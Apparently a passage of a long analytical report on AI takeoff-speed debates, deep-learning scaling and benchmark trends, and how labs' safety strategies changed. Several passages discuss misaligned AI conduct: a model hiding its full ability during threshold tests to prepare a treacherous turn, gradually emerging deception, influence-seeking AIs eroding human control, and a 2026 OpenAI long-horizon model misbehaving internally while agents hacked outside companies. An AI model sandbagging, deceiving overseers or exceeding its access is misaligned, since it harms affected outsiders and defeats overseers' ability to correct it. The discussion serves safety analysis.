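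Even if nobody bets, a vague view loses credibility when a rival view predicts the outcome more confidently. Suppose Yudkowsky had given smooth growth in Codex's income a 20 percent chance and Christiano had given it 60 percent. If growth had then been smooth, the odds would have shifted threefold towards Christiano's view, even though Yudkowsky had never ruled it out. They later found one question on which their forecasts differed, which was how soon an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached that level in 2025.

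### The sharp left turn

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, gave a related reason to doubt that gradual progress would make people safe. He predicted a "sharp left turn", when AI systems start to work really well in areas far beyond their training and become able to reshape the world. He thought their alignment would predictably fail to carry over to those areas. For example, if an AI were trained to write software and be polite to customers, its problem-solving skills might also work in biology or politics, but its training in politeness might do little to guide how it used power there.

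This prediction doesn't imply that takeoff will be short. The world could adapt to useful AI for ten years before the turn, and its safety methods could still stop working. But the prediction does require the range of an AI's abilities to widen fairly suddenly. If they spread to one new area at a time, developers could check the AI's behaviour in each before moving on.

Human evolution was again the main precedent, and critics again disputed it. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that the human case had causes specific to evolution. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and only slight changes in the species' genes remain. When humans began to pass on what they learned, that knowledge could accumulate, and progress jumped. AI developers can already keep what a system learns and build on it, so they should not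 expect a similar jump in progress. This is a strong objection to using human history as evidence for a sharp left turn, but an AI could still generalise abruptly for some other reason.

*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the argument, also presents the opposite case, that alignment will generalise further than capabilities. It suggests that the disagreement comes partly from different assumptions about how independently AIs will work. People can correct an AI's behaviour in a new area if they are supervising it there, but not if it enters the area and works out what to do alone. The review is mostly pessimistic about the outcome.

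## What did the path of deep learning show?

In 2008 there was little AI progress to examine, so the debate relied on arguments about chimpanzees and steamships. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, has since provided much more evidence. It took over most AI research in the years after AlexNet's win in 2012. Its record fits the forecasts of smooth progress and close competition fairly well, but it fits the forecast of an early economic transformation much less well.

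### Scaling laws

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published measurements of how language models improve as developers spend more on them. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its "loss" is a measure of how badly it predicts. Loss fell along a smooth curve as the researchers increased the size of the model, the amount of text or the computing power. For computing power C, the curve was roughly

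loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in computing therefore cut the loss by about 11 percent. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they used. Progress was just as smooth with the corrected balance of model size and text.

The progress of deep learning did not fit well with Bostrom's idea of a missing last component. Language models could do a little at small sizes and more at larger ones, and a developer could estimate the next model's loss before training it. But the worry is about what models can do, and that could still change suddenly while loss fell smoothly.

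Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, reported changes of this kind in 2022. On dozens of tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and above it they did well. They called these abilities emergent because extrapolating from smaller models could not have predicted them. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford argued that many of the jumps came from how the tasks were scored.

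Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

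The values in the left-hand column can rise steadily for years while those in the right-hand column stay near zero and then rise sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, most of the jumps they examined became gradual curves.

They gave a good reason to doubt that anything sudden happens inside the model. This is only partly reassuring, because partial success is worthless in many tasks. A hacker who gets nine steps out of ten right has usually not broken in. Yudkowsky's reactor example made the same point. But someone who tracks the individual steps can anticipate a jump in overall success, if they know which steps to track.

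### Fourteen points a year

Any single test soon becomes too easy for new models, so Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The units are abstract, but on some tests, models go from getting most questions wrong to getting most right within a few points on the index.

According to Epoch AI, the record score has risen linearly, by about 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. The record among models of the older kind had risen by only about 6 points a year.

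The date and size of this acceleration depend on the method. In another analysis, Epoch AI dated it to April 2024 and put its size at 90 percent. Epoch AI also mentioned a 40 percent speed-up that October in the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the testing organisation METR. Of four measures Epoch AI examined, three sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no change. Epoch AI suggested that developers had not been training their models for such conditions, but it also had only about a year of earlier data for that measure.

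Reasoning models sped up progress, but the jump was too small to count as a discontinuity by the standard AI Impacts used for ships and telegraphs. OpenAI's o1 scored about 143 in December 2024, when the older trend had reached 134. That difference equals about 16 months of progress at the old rate, and AI Impacts required at least ten years.

The newest models have scored above even the steeper line. Epoch's trend reaches 168 in mid-November 2026, with a 90 percent range of 164 to 174 for the next record. Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174, which is about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of the range. Some of the difference may come from changes in measurement. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave OpenAI's previous leading model 166, and Epoch later gave it 169. One or two models at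 the edge of the range could be the start of another acceleration, but it would take several more to show it.

### How close the leaders have been

Eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with it. Near-ties have been common. Google took the lead on Epoch's index on 31 March 2025, lost it to OpenAI 16 days later, and led again for 23 days from 18 November that year. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in June 2026 by less than one point, well within the uncertainty of the scores.

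The leader also depends on the subject. At the time of Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra led overall and in mathematics, but Anthropic's Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, by 167 to 164. Software engineering arguably matters more than mathematics for AI that improves AI.

Chinese developers have been further behind. Two of them, DeepSeek and Moonshot, are known for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One way to measure how far behind they are is to count the time between when a model first beat a score and when they reached that score. Epoch AI's figures give the following gaps.

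| Model | Release | Score | First model with a higher score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | OpenAI's o1, December 2024 | About 1 month |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | OpenAI's o3, April 2025 | About 7 months |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 157.3 | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | About 4 months |

The leading American companies have been weeks apart, and the best open-weight models have been some months behind them. These gaps are more like the one between the first Soviet and American satellites than the four years between the American and Soviet fission bombs. They fit Hanson's expectation that leaks and imitation keep leads short, though they may be small partly because followers copied the leaders' models.

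Public scores leave out models that companies haven't released. On 4 December 2026, *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) reported figures from Anthropic, which uses its own version of the index. On that scale, an internal model scored 186.3 and the best public model scored 179.4. A company with a much better private model could be further ahead than public scores suggest. If its rivals are holding back similar models, the real gaps may be about the same as the public ones, but outsiders can't check.

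### The end of the basement project

Early accounts of a local takeoff often involved a small team that nobody had noticed, which was plausible only if AGI needed little hardware. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps on one from 1996. The idea of "a brain in a box in a basement" came up repeatedly in the 2011 discussion at Jane Street.

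Deep learning instead relied on rapidly growing computing power, which doubled about every six months in the largest training runs between 2012 and 2020, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a LessWrong review of the two men's predictions. At that rate, computing power grows about 65,000-fold in eight years. Sam Altman later said that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had cost more than $100 million to train.

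Spending on this scale makes a project hard to hide. Its founders need investors, who want to see products long before AGI arrives. They also need chips, buildings and electricity, which suppliers and neighbours will notice, and hundreds of employees, who can leave for a rival. A team with a new idea but no computers would have to take the idea to someone who has them. The hardware overhang that Bostrom and Yudkowsky worried about also shrank, because the developers of the strongest models were already using an enormous amount of computing power.

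But the result also differs somewhat from the world Hanson described. He expected improvements to come from a broad community of builders and users. High costs have excluded most of that community from training the strongest models, and a handful of companies now do it. The small, unknown project has become implausible, but a secret project inside a large company remains plausible because the company already has the chips and the staff.

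Better algorithms could make small projects somewhat more competitive again. A commenter on the LessWrong review pointed to models with 13 billion parameters that seemed to match previous-generation models ten times their size, using a tenth of the training compute. But the same discoveries would also help the companies with the most chips, so a small project would need a discovery that those companies had missed.

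### The economy so far

In 2018, Christiano forecast that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Neither doubling has happened, so the forecast has not failed yet. A four-year doubling would take growth of about 19 percent a year, and the world economy is still growing by roughly 3 percent.

AI companies' sales are large for a young industry but still a tiny share of the world economy. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal, or about 0.04 percent of world output of around $120 trillion. If the whole industry sold five times as much as OpenAI, or 0.2 percent of world output, and its sales tripled every year, they would take nearly six years to match everything else that people produce. World growth would look ordinary for the first two or three of those years,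 so a tiny share today is compatible with a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense. Tripling is a generous assumption, though, because OpenAI's annualised revenue had barely changed in the two months to the end of November.

Short timelines are a bigger problem for the forecast. If the first one-year doubling starts in January 2029, the last four-year period that could come before it began in January 2025. If output grew by 3 percent in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 37 percent in both 2027 and 2028 to double in time. Anyone who expects explosive growth by then should therefore expect Christiano's condition to fail, though this problem doesn't arise for someone who expects it in 2040.

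The economist Charles Jones has argued that AI will probably affect growth only modestly for a decade or two, even if AI itself keeps improving rapidly (summarised in the economics blog Conversable Economist, 2026). American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, even as electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Jones's explanation is that the weakest link in production limits total output. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so making it free would leave the other 98 percent as costly as before.

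In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which accounts for half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by 19 percent. Christiano's forecast of a four-year doubling requires about that much growth every year for four years, so on these assumptions replacing all cognitive labour would provide only one of the four years of growth. The calculation is limited because it covers only the gain from replacing workers. If AI also invented better robots and power stations, it could strengthen the weak links themselves.

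Another, simpler reason for the small effect is that high scores do not make a model a good employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met Epoch's standard for its employees.

So far, AI's abilities have grown much faster than its effect on economic output. This is closer to Yudkowsky's 2021 forecast of ordinary growth until very near the end than to Christiano's expectations. But Yudkowsky's explanation relied heavily on regulation, whereas weak links and unreliable models explain the same facts without it.

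### Scoring the 2008 debate

The LessWrong review covered the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, including later material up to 2013, and picked out predictions on which there was now strong evidence. For each one, it compared how surprised Hanson's and Yudkowsky's followers would have been by what happened.

| Subject | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a huge database of facts that people enter by hand | Almost worthless | Promising | Yudkowsky |
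| AI or brain emulations first | AI | Emulations, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, weakly |
| Sharing learned content between AI systems | Very hard | Easier once designs converge | Hanson |
| Using one project's improvements in another | Rarely possible | Common | Hanson |
| Main source of progress | Algorithms | Hardware and accumulated content | Hanson |
| Need for existing human knowledge | Small, with the right design | Large | Unclear, perhaps Hanson |
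| Number of insights needed | About ten, or fewer | Very many small ones | Depends on the reading |

Overall, the review put Hanson slightly ahead, giving particular weight to the row on algorithms and hardware. AlexNet's success, for example, came mostly from running a larger network on graphics chips, which is close to Hanson's claim that AI advances when cheaper hardware lets people "implement old methods more vigorously".

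Some readers disputed the review's verdict on sharing content. The review had pointed out that people can merge two image generators by averaging their internal numbers if both come from the same original model. One commenter replied that this does not work for language models, which can learn from each other's outputs but not from each other's internal representations. Another thought that developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch, as Yudkowsky would have expected. These objections are reasonable, but they matter less for locality than the row below the one they dispute. Nearly all the leading developers use versions of one design, the transformer, so an improvement that one of them publishes can help the rest, whether or not their AIs can share content directly.

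The evidence on how much AI depends on human knowledge has shifted over time. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying a single human game. Yudkowsky took this as strong evidence that accumulated human skill counts for little. Hanson answered that his view had always allowed for narrow tools improving quickly on their own. Later language models learned from a large share of everything people have written, which fits Hanson's view much better. More recent reasoning models also learn from their own attempts at problems, so the question is still open.

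In September 2021 Yudkowsky admitted that deep learning had surprised him by scaling and generalising much faster and earlier during the 2010s than in the picture he had argued for against Hanson. He did not count this in Hanson's favour, because he thought systems such as GPT-3 were simpler and more general than either man had expected, and that Hanson had been further off. The LessWrong review agreed that simple networks now do many different things, but could not find the argument that Yudkowsky remembered making about this in the debate.

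He also acknowledged that recent results had come from "people spending huge compute", but attributed this to the limits of the researchers rather than to any basic fact about computer science. He may be right, and a superintelligence might well fit on an old desktop. But human researchers have to build the first AGI, so their limits will determine how much compute it will need.

### A gold medal by 2025

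The other forecast that people could score was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. In early 2022, Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. An AI built before the contest had to win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the same time limits as the contestants. Christiano gave this a probability of 8 percent. Yudkowsky had said at least 16 percent, which Christiano counted as 16. Christiano separately gave a 4 percent probability to an AI solving the hardest problem from one of those years.

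In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. It worked in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes an OpenAI researcher who stressed that the model had not used a narrow method designed for the task. Google DeepMind announced a gold-level result within days.

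There was some doubt whether this met the terms, because Yudkowsky had originally spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano had said on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he hoped to resolve it based on whether the AI existed before the contest. The market eventually resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result doubles the odds in his favour. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky's forecasts two thirds of the weight. Had no AI won gold, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by only a tenth (92/84 ≈ 1.1). The doubling is a modest shift, and it assumes that both forecasts followed from the men's wider views. Christiano said that neither had thought about the question very carefully. He also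 suspected that most people working in deep learning would have gone higher than 16 percent. If so, Yudkowsky's success is better evidence for their ordinary optimism than for his theory of takeoff.

Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, because it would suggest that engineering effort mattered more than gradual scaling. The change would be smaller, he wrote, if no AI solved the hardest problems. Both companies' systems solved five of the six problems in 2025 and failed on the last, so the smaller change applies. He also warned that the result would reveal little about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had previously invested in automated theorem proving. His own view would lead one to expect surprises in such neglected fields.

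### When people stop doing the research

People who still expect a fast takeoff can fairly reply to much of this record that they never claimed progress would be explosive while humans did the work. Bostrom placed the explosive phase after the crossover, and Yudkowsky tied it to AI that could redesign itself. Until then, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire researchers and buy chips, so smooth progress is roughly what one would expect on either view.

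Deep learning's smooth progress so far is strong evidence against the view that nearly everything would fail until the last component arrived, but only weak evidence against a fast takeoff through self-improvement. Suppose someone who held the first view would have given such progress a 10 percent chance, someone who expected a fast takeoff through self-improvement 60 percent, and someone who expected a slow takeoff 90 percent. The progress then favours the slow view over the first by nine to one, but over the second by only 1.5 to 1.

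The reply gives less support to the idea that takeoff would be local. When AI takes over the research, each company will start from its position at that time. At present, several large companies are a few weeks or months apart, use similar methods and depend on the same chips. A single project could still pull ahead, but it would start with close, well-funded rivals.

The reply also becomes easier to test as AI does more of the work. If the feedback loop is strong, progress should speed up noticeably while people are still involved, and METR has already estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on some tasks as they did up to late 2025. It is too early to tell from this which kind of takeoff is under way, because exponential and explosive growth look similar at first.

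## Which strategic conclusions changed once gradual progress was expected?

AI companies and safety researchers had to plan before anyone knew which kind of takeoff to expect. From about 2018, many of them planned for gradual progress and so dropped an assumption behind several older conclusions.

| Old conclusion | What it assumed | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must solve alignment in advance, mainly through theory | Weaker systems will teach them little about the dangerous one | Studying existing models and releasing stronger ones step by step |
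| Safety methods must work for an AI of any strength | Ability could jump to any level without warning | Planning a few generations ahead, with thresholds that trigger new precautions |
| One AI, or its owner, will dominate the world | One project gets far ahead of the rest | Many AI systems sharing the work across the economy |
| The leader should use its AI for a pivotal act | A large lead, and institutions too slow to help | Common standards and agreed slowdowns |
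| Disaster will be a sudden takeover | A single system becomes overwhelmingly powerful | A longer list of dangers, including a gradual loss of human control |

The new conclusions about testing and planning rest on continuity, while those about a single winner rest on locality.

### Releasing systems in order to learn from them

OpenAI stated this change most clearly in *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025. The company wrote that it "used to view the development of AGI as a discontinuous moment", when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but had come to see the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

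A company that expects AI to become powerful in a single jump can do little except practise for it, for example by handling weak models as if they were dangerous. OpenAI said it took this approach when it held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019. But if each system is only somewhat stronger than the one before, the current system's faults are the best available guide to the next one's. The company should then release the current system, watch how people use and misuse it, fix what goes wrong and build the next one. This approach, called iterative deployment, is why OpenAI now thinks that releasing models helps safety.

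Iterative deployment also makes waiting look riskier. If AI ability rises by 10 points a year on some scale, the public sees steps of 5 points from a company that releases a model every six months, but a single step of 30 from one that keeps its models private for three years. During those three years, nobody outside the company has found the models' faults or prepared for their effects.

OpenAI had already committed itself to this approach in its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which said it would deploy less powerful versions of the technology to "minimize 'one shot to get it right' scenarios". Altman's draft had said "avoid" instead of "minimize". Soares, who commented on the draft, doubted that releasing weak systems would help with the single chance he foresaw or smooth out the sharp changes he expected. "Minimize" is easier to defend, because some AI will still be the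 first that could overpower humanity.

OpenAI also did not promise to release everything. In 2023 it said it would change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted. In 2025 it mentioned giving a future model only to trusted users, or keeping the model private and releasing technologies it had developed.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test of iterative deployment from that year. The company had trained a model to work alone for long periods and was using it internally on a limited scale. The model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring that follows whole sequences of actions instead of single steps, and then restored limited access. This is how iterative deployment should work, and a purely theoretical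 programme would probably not have found the same faults. The approach worked because the model was too weak to stop anyone from pausing it. In the same months, OpenAI's agents also reached the internet and hacked other companies, so some of the failures that OpenAI learned from harmed outsiders.

### Does gradual mean safe?

Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and took part in the discussions about releasing GPT-2, objected to the company's account of that release. He said that none of the caution came from thinking AGI would arrive suddenly (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each stage, which he considered fully consistent with iterative deployment. He feared that the company was now setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing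 models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

He was right to separate caution from beliefs about continuity. Someone who expects smooth progress can still learn from releasing a model to only a hundred testers, which does less harm than a worldwide release if the model turns out to be dangerous. A larger release will reveal more, because more people will try more things. How much of that extra information is worth the extra risk depends on the model, so expecting smooth progress isn't enough to decide how widely to release it.

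Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would always be so similar.

The size of each step also depends on how fast the technology is moving. In MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, a writer speaking only for themselves pointed out that "continuous" progress follows an earlier trend but can be fast. OpenAI expected the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s, and expected the transformation to start within a few years. The writer took this to mean centuries of change in a few years, and argued that such upheaval would not be safe just because it was predictable.

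That reading goes slightly beyond OpenAI's words, since the company gave a starting date for the change but no duration. The omission still supports the complaint, because iterative deployment helps much more in a long transition than in a short one. Suppose the change amounts to 500 years of progress at the old rate, and a company releases a model every six months. If the change takes 50 years, each release brings five years' worth of progress. If it takes five years, each release brings 50 years' worth, and people still have only six months to adjust before the next.

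The MIRI piece also questions OpenAI's hope that more capable AI will help to align superintelligence. Even if progress is smooth, this plan works only if AI can solve alignment before it can cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows which of those capabilities will come first or how far apart they are, and a developer could reach the dangerous one first even if each advance is small.

### What Google DeepMind assumes

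*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's technical plan, is more exact about what is expected to be continuous. One of the plan's assumptions is "approximate continuity", which means that general AI ability will not make large jumps as long as computing power, data and research effort grow fairly steadily. The paper makes no such assumption about calendar time. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI which automates research will start a runaway feedback loop, and that ability will then jump over a short period. This would still be continuous by their definition, because research effort would have jumped as well.

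This definition allows for a very fast takeoff, so the plan depends on speeding up safety research too. Suppose a new model reveals a problem that would first become disastrous in a model normally twelve months away. If AI makes progress ten times as fast, that later model arrives in about five weeks. In that time, researchers can do twelve months' worth of safety work if AI also makes their research ten times as fast, but less than four months' worth if it makes it only three times as fast. Shah and colleagues expected the two kinds of research to speed up at similar rates at first, because both involve tasks such as running experiments, but found the longer term hard to predict.

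Faster safety research does little for institutions that AI cannot speed up. A parliament that needs a year to pass a law still has only five weeks in this example, however much the researchers achieve. So if Google DeepMind's assumption holds, researchers can still learn from weaker systems, but policymakers don't get the time Christiano had hoped they would have.

Shah and colleagues thought that if developers went in one step from chatbots to an AI that made all human economic activity obsolete, some major problem would very likely surprise everyone. Without continuity, safety methods would have to work for arbitrarily capable systems, and preparing for every possible increase in ability would become impractical. With continuity, researchers can prepare for the abilities that could plausibly appear over the next few increases in scale and leave the rest until later. Their paper covers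 AI that matches the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and defers most of the new problems that superintelligence would bring. MIRI had made nearly the opposite choice in its 2014 agenda, which concentrated on superintelligence from the start.

Shah and colleagues expect continuous progress partly because thousands of AI researchers work on separate parts of the problem. If a capable AI needs all of those parts, the others will limit what a breakthrough in one can achieve. If the parts are alternatives to one another, overall progress is the sum of many contributions, which rarely jump at the same time. This argument is weaker for a radically new method that makes much of the earlier work irrelevant. The researchers said such a shift would force them to reconsider the whole plan.

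They also cited tests of existing models. In one study, a single factor that accounted for much of the variation in eight standard test scores rose smoothly over a 100,000-fold range of computing power. They accepted that researchers may look for a smooth measure only in hindsight, after the measure they cared about has jumped. In their view, some surprises are tolerable if they are rare, confined to a narrow ability, and too small to take a model from failing at a task to doing it reliably. For example, a model that suddenly became excellent at finding software flaws might still be unable to plan and carry out an attack.

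### Thresholds that need a warning

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets out a procedure that assumes gradual progress. The company identifies a dangerous ability, such as helping an attacker disable a power grid, and chooses a test score as the capability threshold for it. If the company can forecast when its models will reach the threshold, it can prepare security and other protections beforehand. If ability jumped without warning during a takeoff, a model could pass both the threshold and the danger point in the same training run.

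The warning has to come early enough to act on. But forecasts of scores on broad tests can be wrong by up to 20 percentage points when the next model uses ten times as much computing power, according to research that Shah and colleagues cite. Suppose a company's threshold for needing protections is a score of 60 percent, and it forecasts 45 percent for its next model. The true score could be 65 percent, so the company needs its protections ready before it trains the model, even though it expects to stay well below the threshold.

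Individual abilities are harder to predict than broad averages, and danger may come from a single ability. Shah and colleagues searched the published research for tasks on which accuracy had jumped from chance to over 90 percent from one model to the next, and found only a few. GPT-3 made such a jump on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 on a task that researchers had chosen because language models did badly at it. Each model used roughly ten times as much training compute as the one before it. Developers can therefore reduce the risk of surprise by testing after smaller increases in compute.

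Smaller intervals do not help if ability rises after release. Someone outside the company might discover a better way to prompt a model or connect it to other software, and all the model's users could then gain an ability nobody had tested. A threshold also works only if the model shows its full ability during the test, and an AI preparing a treacherous turn would have reason to hide some of it.

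### Many systems instead of one

Early writers usually imagined recursive self-improvement as a single AI redesigning itself. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed an alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). His "comprehensive AI services" would be a large collection of AI systems that each perform a limited task, such as translating a text, designing an engine or testing a program. Some would perform the tasks involved in AI research. As these systems took over more of the research, AI would improve AI without any system rewriting itself.

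Drexler thought that self-transforming agents would arrive later than AI services because they would be harder to build. By then the world would already have superintelligent-level services, including security services that could contain a dangerous agent, so the agent would be much less likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. However, he did not expect a slow takeoff. He wrote that automated research might advance AI surprisingly fast and could produce an intelligence explosion.

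Four years later, Drexler compared this picture with large language models in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He thought his general model still fitted well, but he had expected specialised systems, whereas a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He admitted that this weakened his argument that general systems would be too complicated to build. General agents now looked easier to build than he had thought, and he expected people to build them even though he saw little need for them.

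Companies have since built them, so Drexler's prediction about the order of events looks doubtful. His account of recursive improvement has held up better. Shah and colleagues likewise expected AI to do the same kind of research people do, and did not expect a system to edit its own internal settings in the foreseeable future.

Even if Drexler's account is right, it doesn't rule out a local takeoff. Thousands of AI services could divide up the research and all belong to one company. Drexler wrote that automated research is compatible with strong or weak centralisation. His account gives good reason to doubt that a single AI system will pull far ahead of the rest of the world, but much weaker reason to doubt that a single project will.

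### New reasons for concern

As the assumption of a sudden jump lost support, some researchers asked how much of the case for worrying about AI had depended on it. In a London talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) described a standard disaster story in which one system makes a massive leap and becomes more capable than anything else in existence. Its designers give it a simple goal, and it pursues that goal in ways they never intended and cannot stop.

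Ben Garfinkel doubted both a sudden leap in capability and the order of events in the standard story, in which a system is already enormously capable when somebody gives it a goal. In machine learning, developers usually start with a goal or a source of feedback and make the system more capable as they train it, so they have a chance to notice bad behaviour while the system is still weak. He also noted that most of the writing about AI disasters of this kind came before the rise of deep learning, and that few critics had examined that writing in detail.

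In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski traced three of Bostrom's claims to the assumption of a discontinuous jump: that one AI could gain a decisive advantage, that trial and error could not solve alignment, and that a treacherous turn was likely. The claim about trial and error depends most on that assumption. A decisive advantage can also come from a long enough lead, as in Bostrom's example of two projects six months apart.

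The treacherous turn is more complicated. If progress is gradual, AI systems that deceive clumsily should appear before ones that deceive well, and people could catch some of them. But a treacherous turn requires a period of deception, which a large jump in capability could skip. Gradual progress therefore makes deception less likely to come as a surprise, but it doesn't make deception itself less likely.

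Adamczewski found that newer arguments kept the concern about alignment but no longer relied on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. He attributed these arguments mainly to Christiano and Grace. On their view, companies might deploy AIs with slightly wrong goals throughout the economy, and human values would gradually lose their influence over what happens. A commenter on Adamczewski's post explained that the decisive advantage in Bostrom's scenario depends on the gap between the strongest AI and the next strongest, while the gradual scenario depends on the gap between AIs and people. The second gap can become enormous even if a thousand AIs are equally strong.

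Christiano gave this argument its best-known form in his March 2019 essay "What failure looks like". AI is good at pursuing goals that people can measure, such as higher profits or fewer reported crimes, but these are only rough substitutes for what people want. As AIs take over more decisions, society could become very good at improving the measured results and lose the ability to notice or correct what is going wrong. He also described AIs that seek influence and behave well until a crisis makes many of them fail together, so the final loss of control could be abrupt even in a gradual takeoff.

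The same commenter doubted that people would fix the faults while the AIs were still weak, because a fault may be easy to see but hard to repair, and a slightly misaligned system may be useful enough to keep. That is plausible, since companies already sell products with known defects, but it doesn't show that faults in AIs would add up to a catastrophe. Adamczewski noted that nobody had worked out the newer arguments in as much detail as Bostrom had worked out his.

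Adamczewski also discussed risks that had little to do with alignment: the misuse of AI, war between great powers, and competition that erodes human values. None of these requires a sudden jump in AI capabilities, but he thought few of them threatened humanity's whole future. Garfinkel warned about "justification drift", in which people's interest in AI risk stays constant while their reasons for it change. This may mean that they chose the conclusion first. He still thought the subject deserved more work, partly because fewer than a hundred people were then working on its long-term side. His warning is a reason to examine each new argument closely, but an argument can be sound even if the people making it were already worried.

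### Agreed slowdowns

A pivotal act requires one project that can overrule everyone else. If several projects are similarly capable, they can reduce the danger only by coordinating. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, and that AGI projects would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. It supported independent audits before releases and, for the most advanced projects, an agreed limit on the growth of training compute. Later that year its leaders suggested a yearly limit on how fast frontier AI capability could grow.

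These proposals resemble the pivotal process that Critch had wanted, and like it, they depend on every party cooperating. If five companies each have an independent 90 percent chance of keeping to an agreement, the chance that all five do so is only 59 percent. Governments can raise those odds with inspections and penalties, if they have time to set them up. A pivotal act requires only one project to succeed, so it appealed to people who didn't expect to have time or cooperation.

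### Why MIRI began to call for a halt

MIRI also gave up its technical plan, but not because it had accepted a slow takeoff. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research programme MIRI had started in 2017 had largely failed. In early 2024 MIRI explained that in 2023 it had put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

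One reason was that MIRI no longer expected researchers to solve alignment in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some of its staff expected, which suggested that dangerous AI might need few further discoveries. The other, more hopeful reason was that politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. At a US Senate meeting, the majority leader opened by asking attendees how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

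Neither reason has much to do with takeoff speed. A halt also makes good sense to someone who expects a fast takeoff, because governments that could not respond during one could still act before it began. People who expect gradual progress can hope to use warnings that arrive during the takeoff, whereas MIRI wanted states to stop while the danger was still mostly a prediction. Where governments were not ready to do that, it asked them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later.

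Under the new plan, MIRI still wanted to end the acute risk period, but it now hoped that governments, rather than a limited AI, would do it. Yudkowsky and Soares thought that people should put off work on alignment until they had found ways to make humans more intelligent.

### Worries that outlasted the fast takeoff

Much of the older thinking is compatible with gradual progress, as OpenAI's statements show. In 2023 OpenAI warned that a misaligned superintelligence, or an authoritarian state with a decisive lead in superintelligence, could do grievous harm to the world. It also expected that even a transition that started slowly would probably go quite fast in its final stages. A company can therefore release its models step by step and still believe that the last few steps will come too quickly for gradual release to work.

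Concern about racing also survived, and close competition may have strengthened it. In Bostrom's model, the danger rises with the number of competing teams. A commenter on Adamczewski's post added that an arms race requires only that people expect a sudden advantage for whoever moves first. Two governments may race because each fears the other will have a fast takeoff, even if none is possible.

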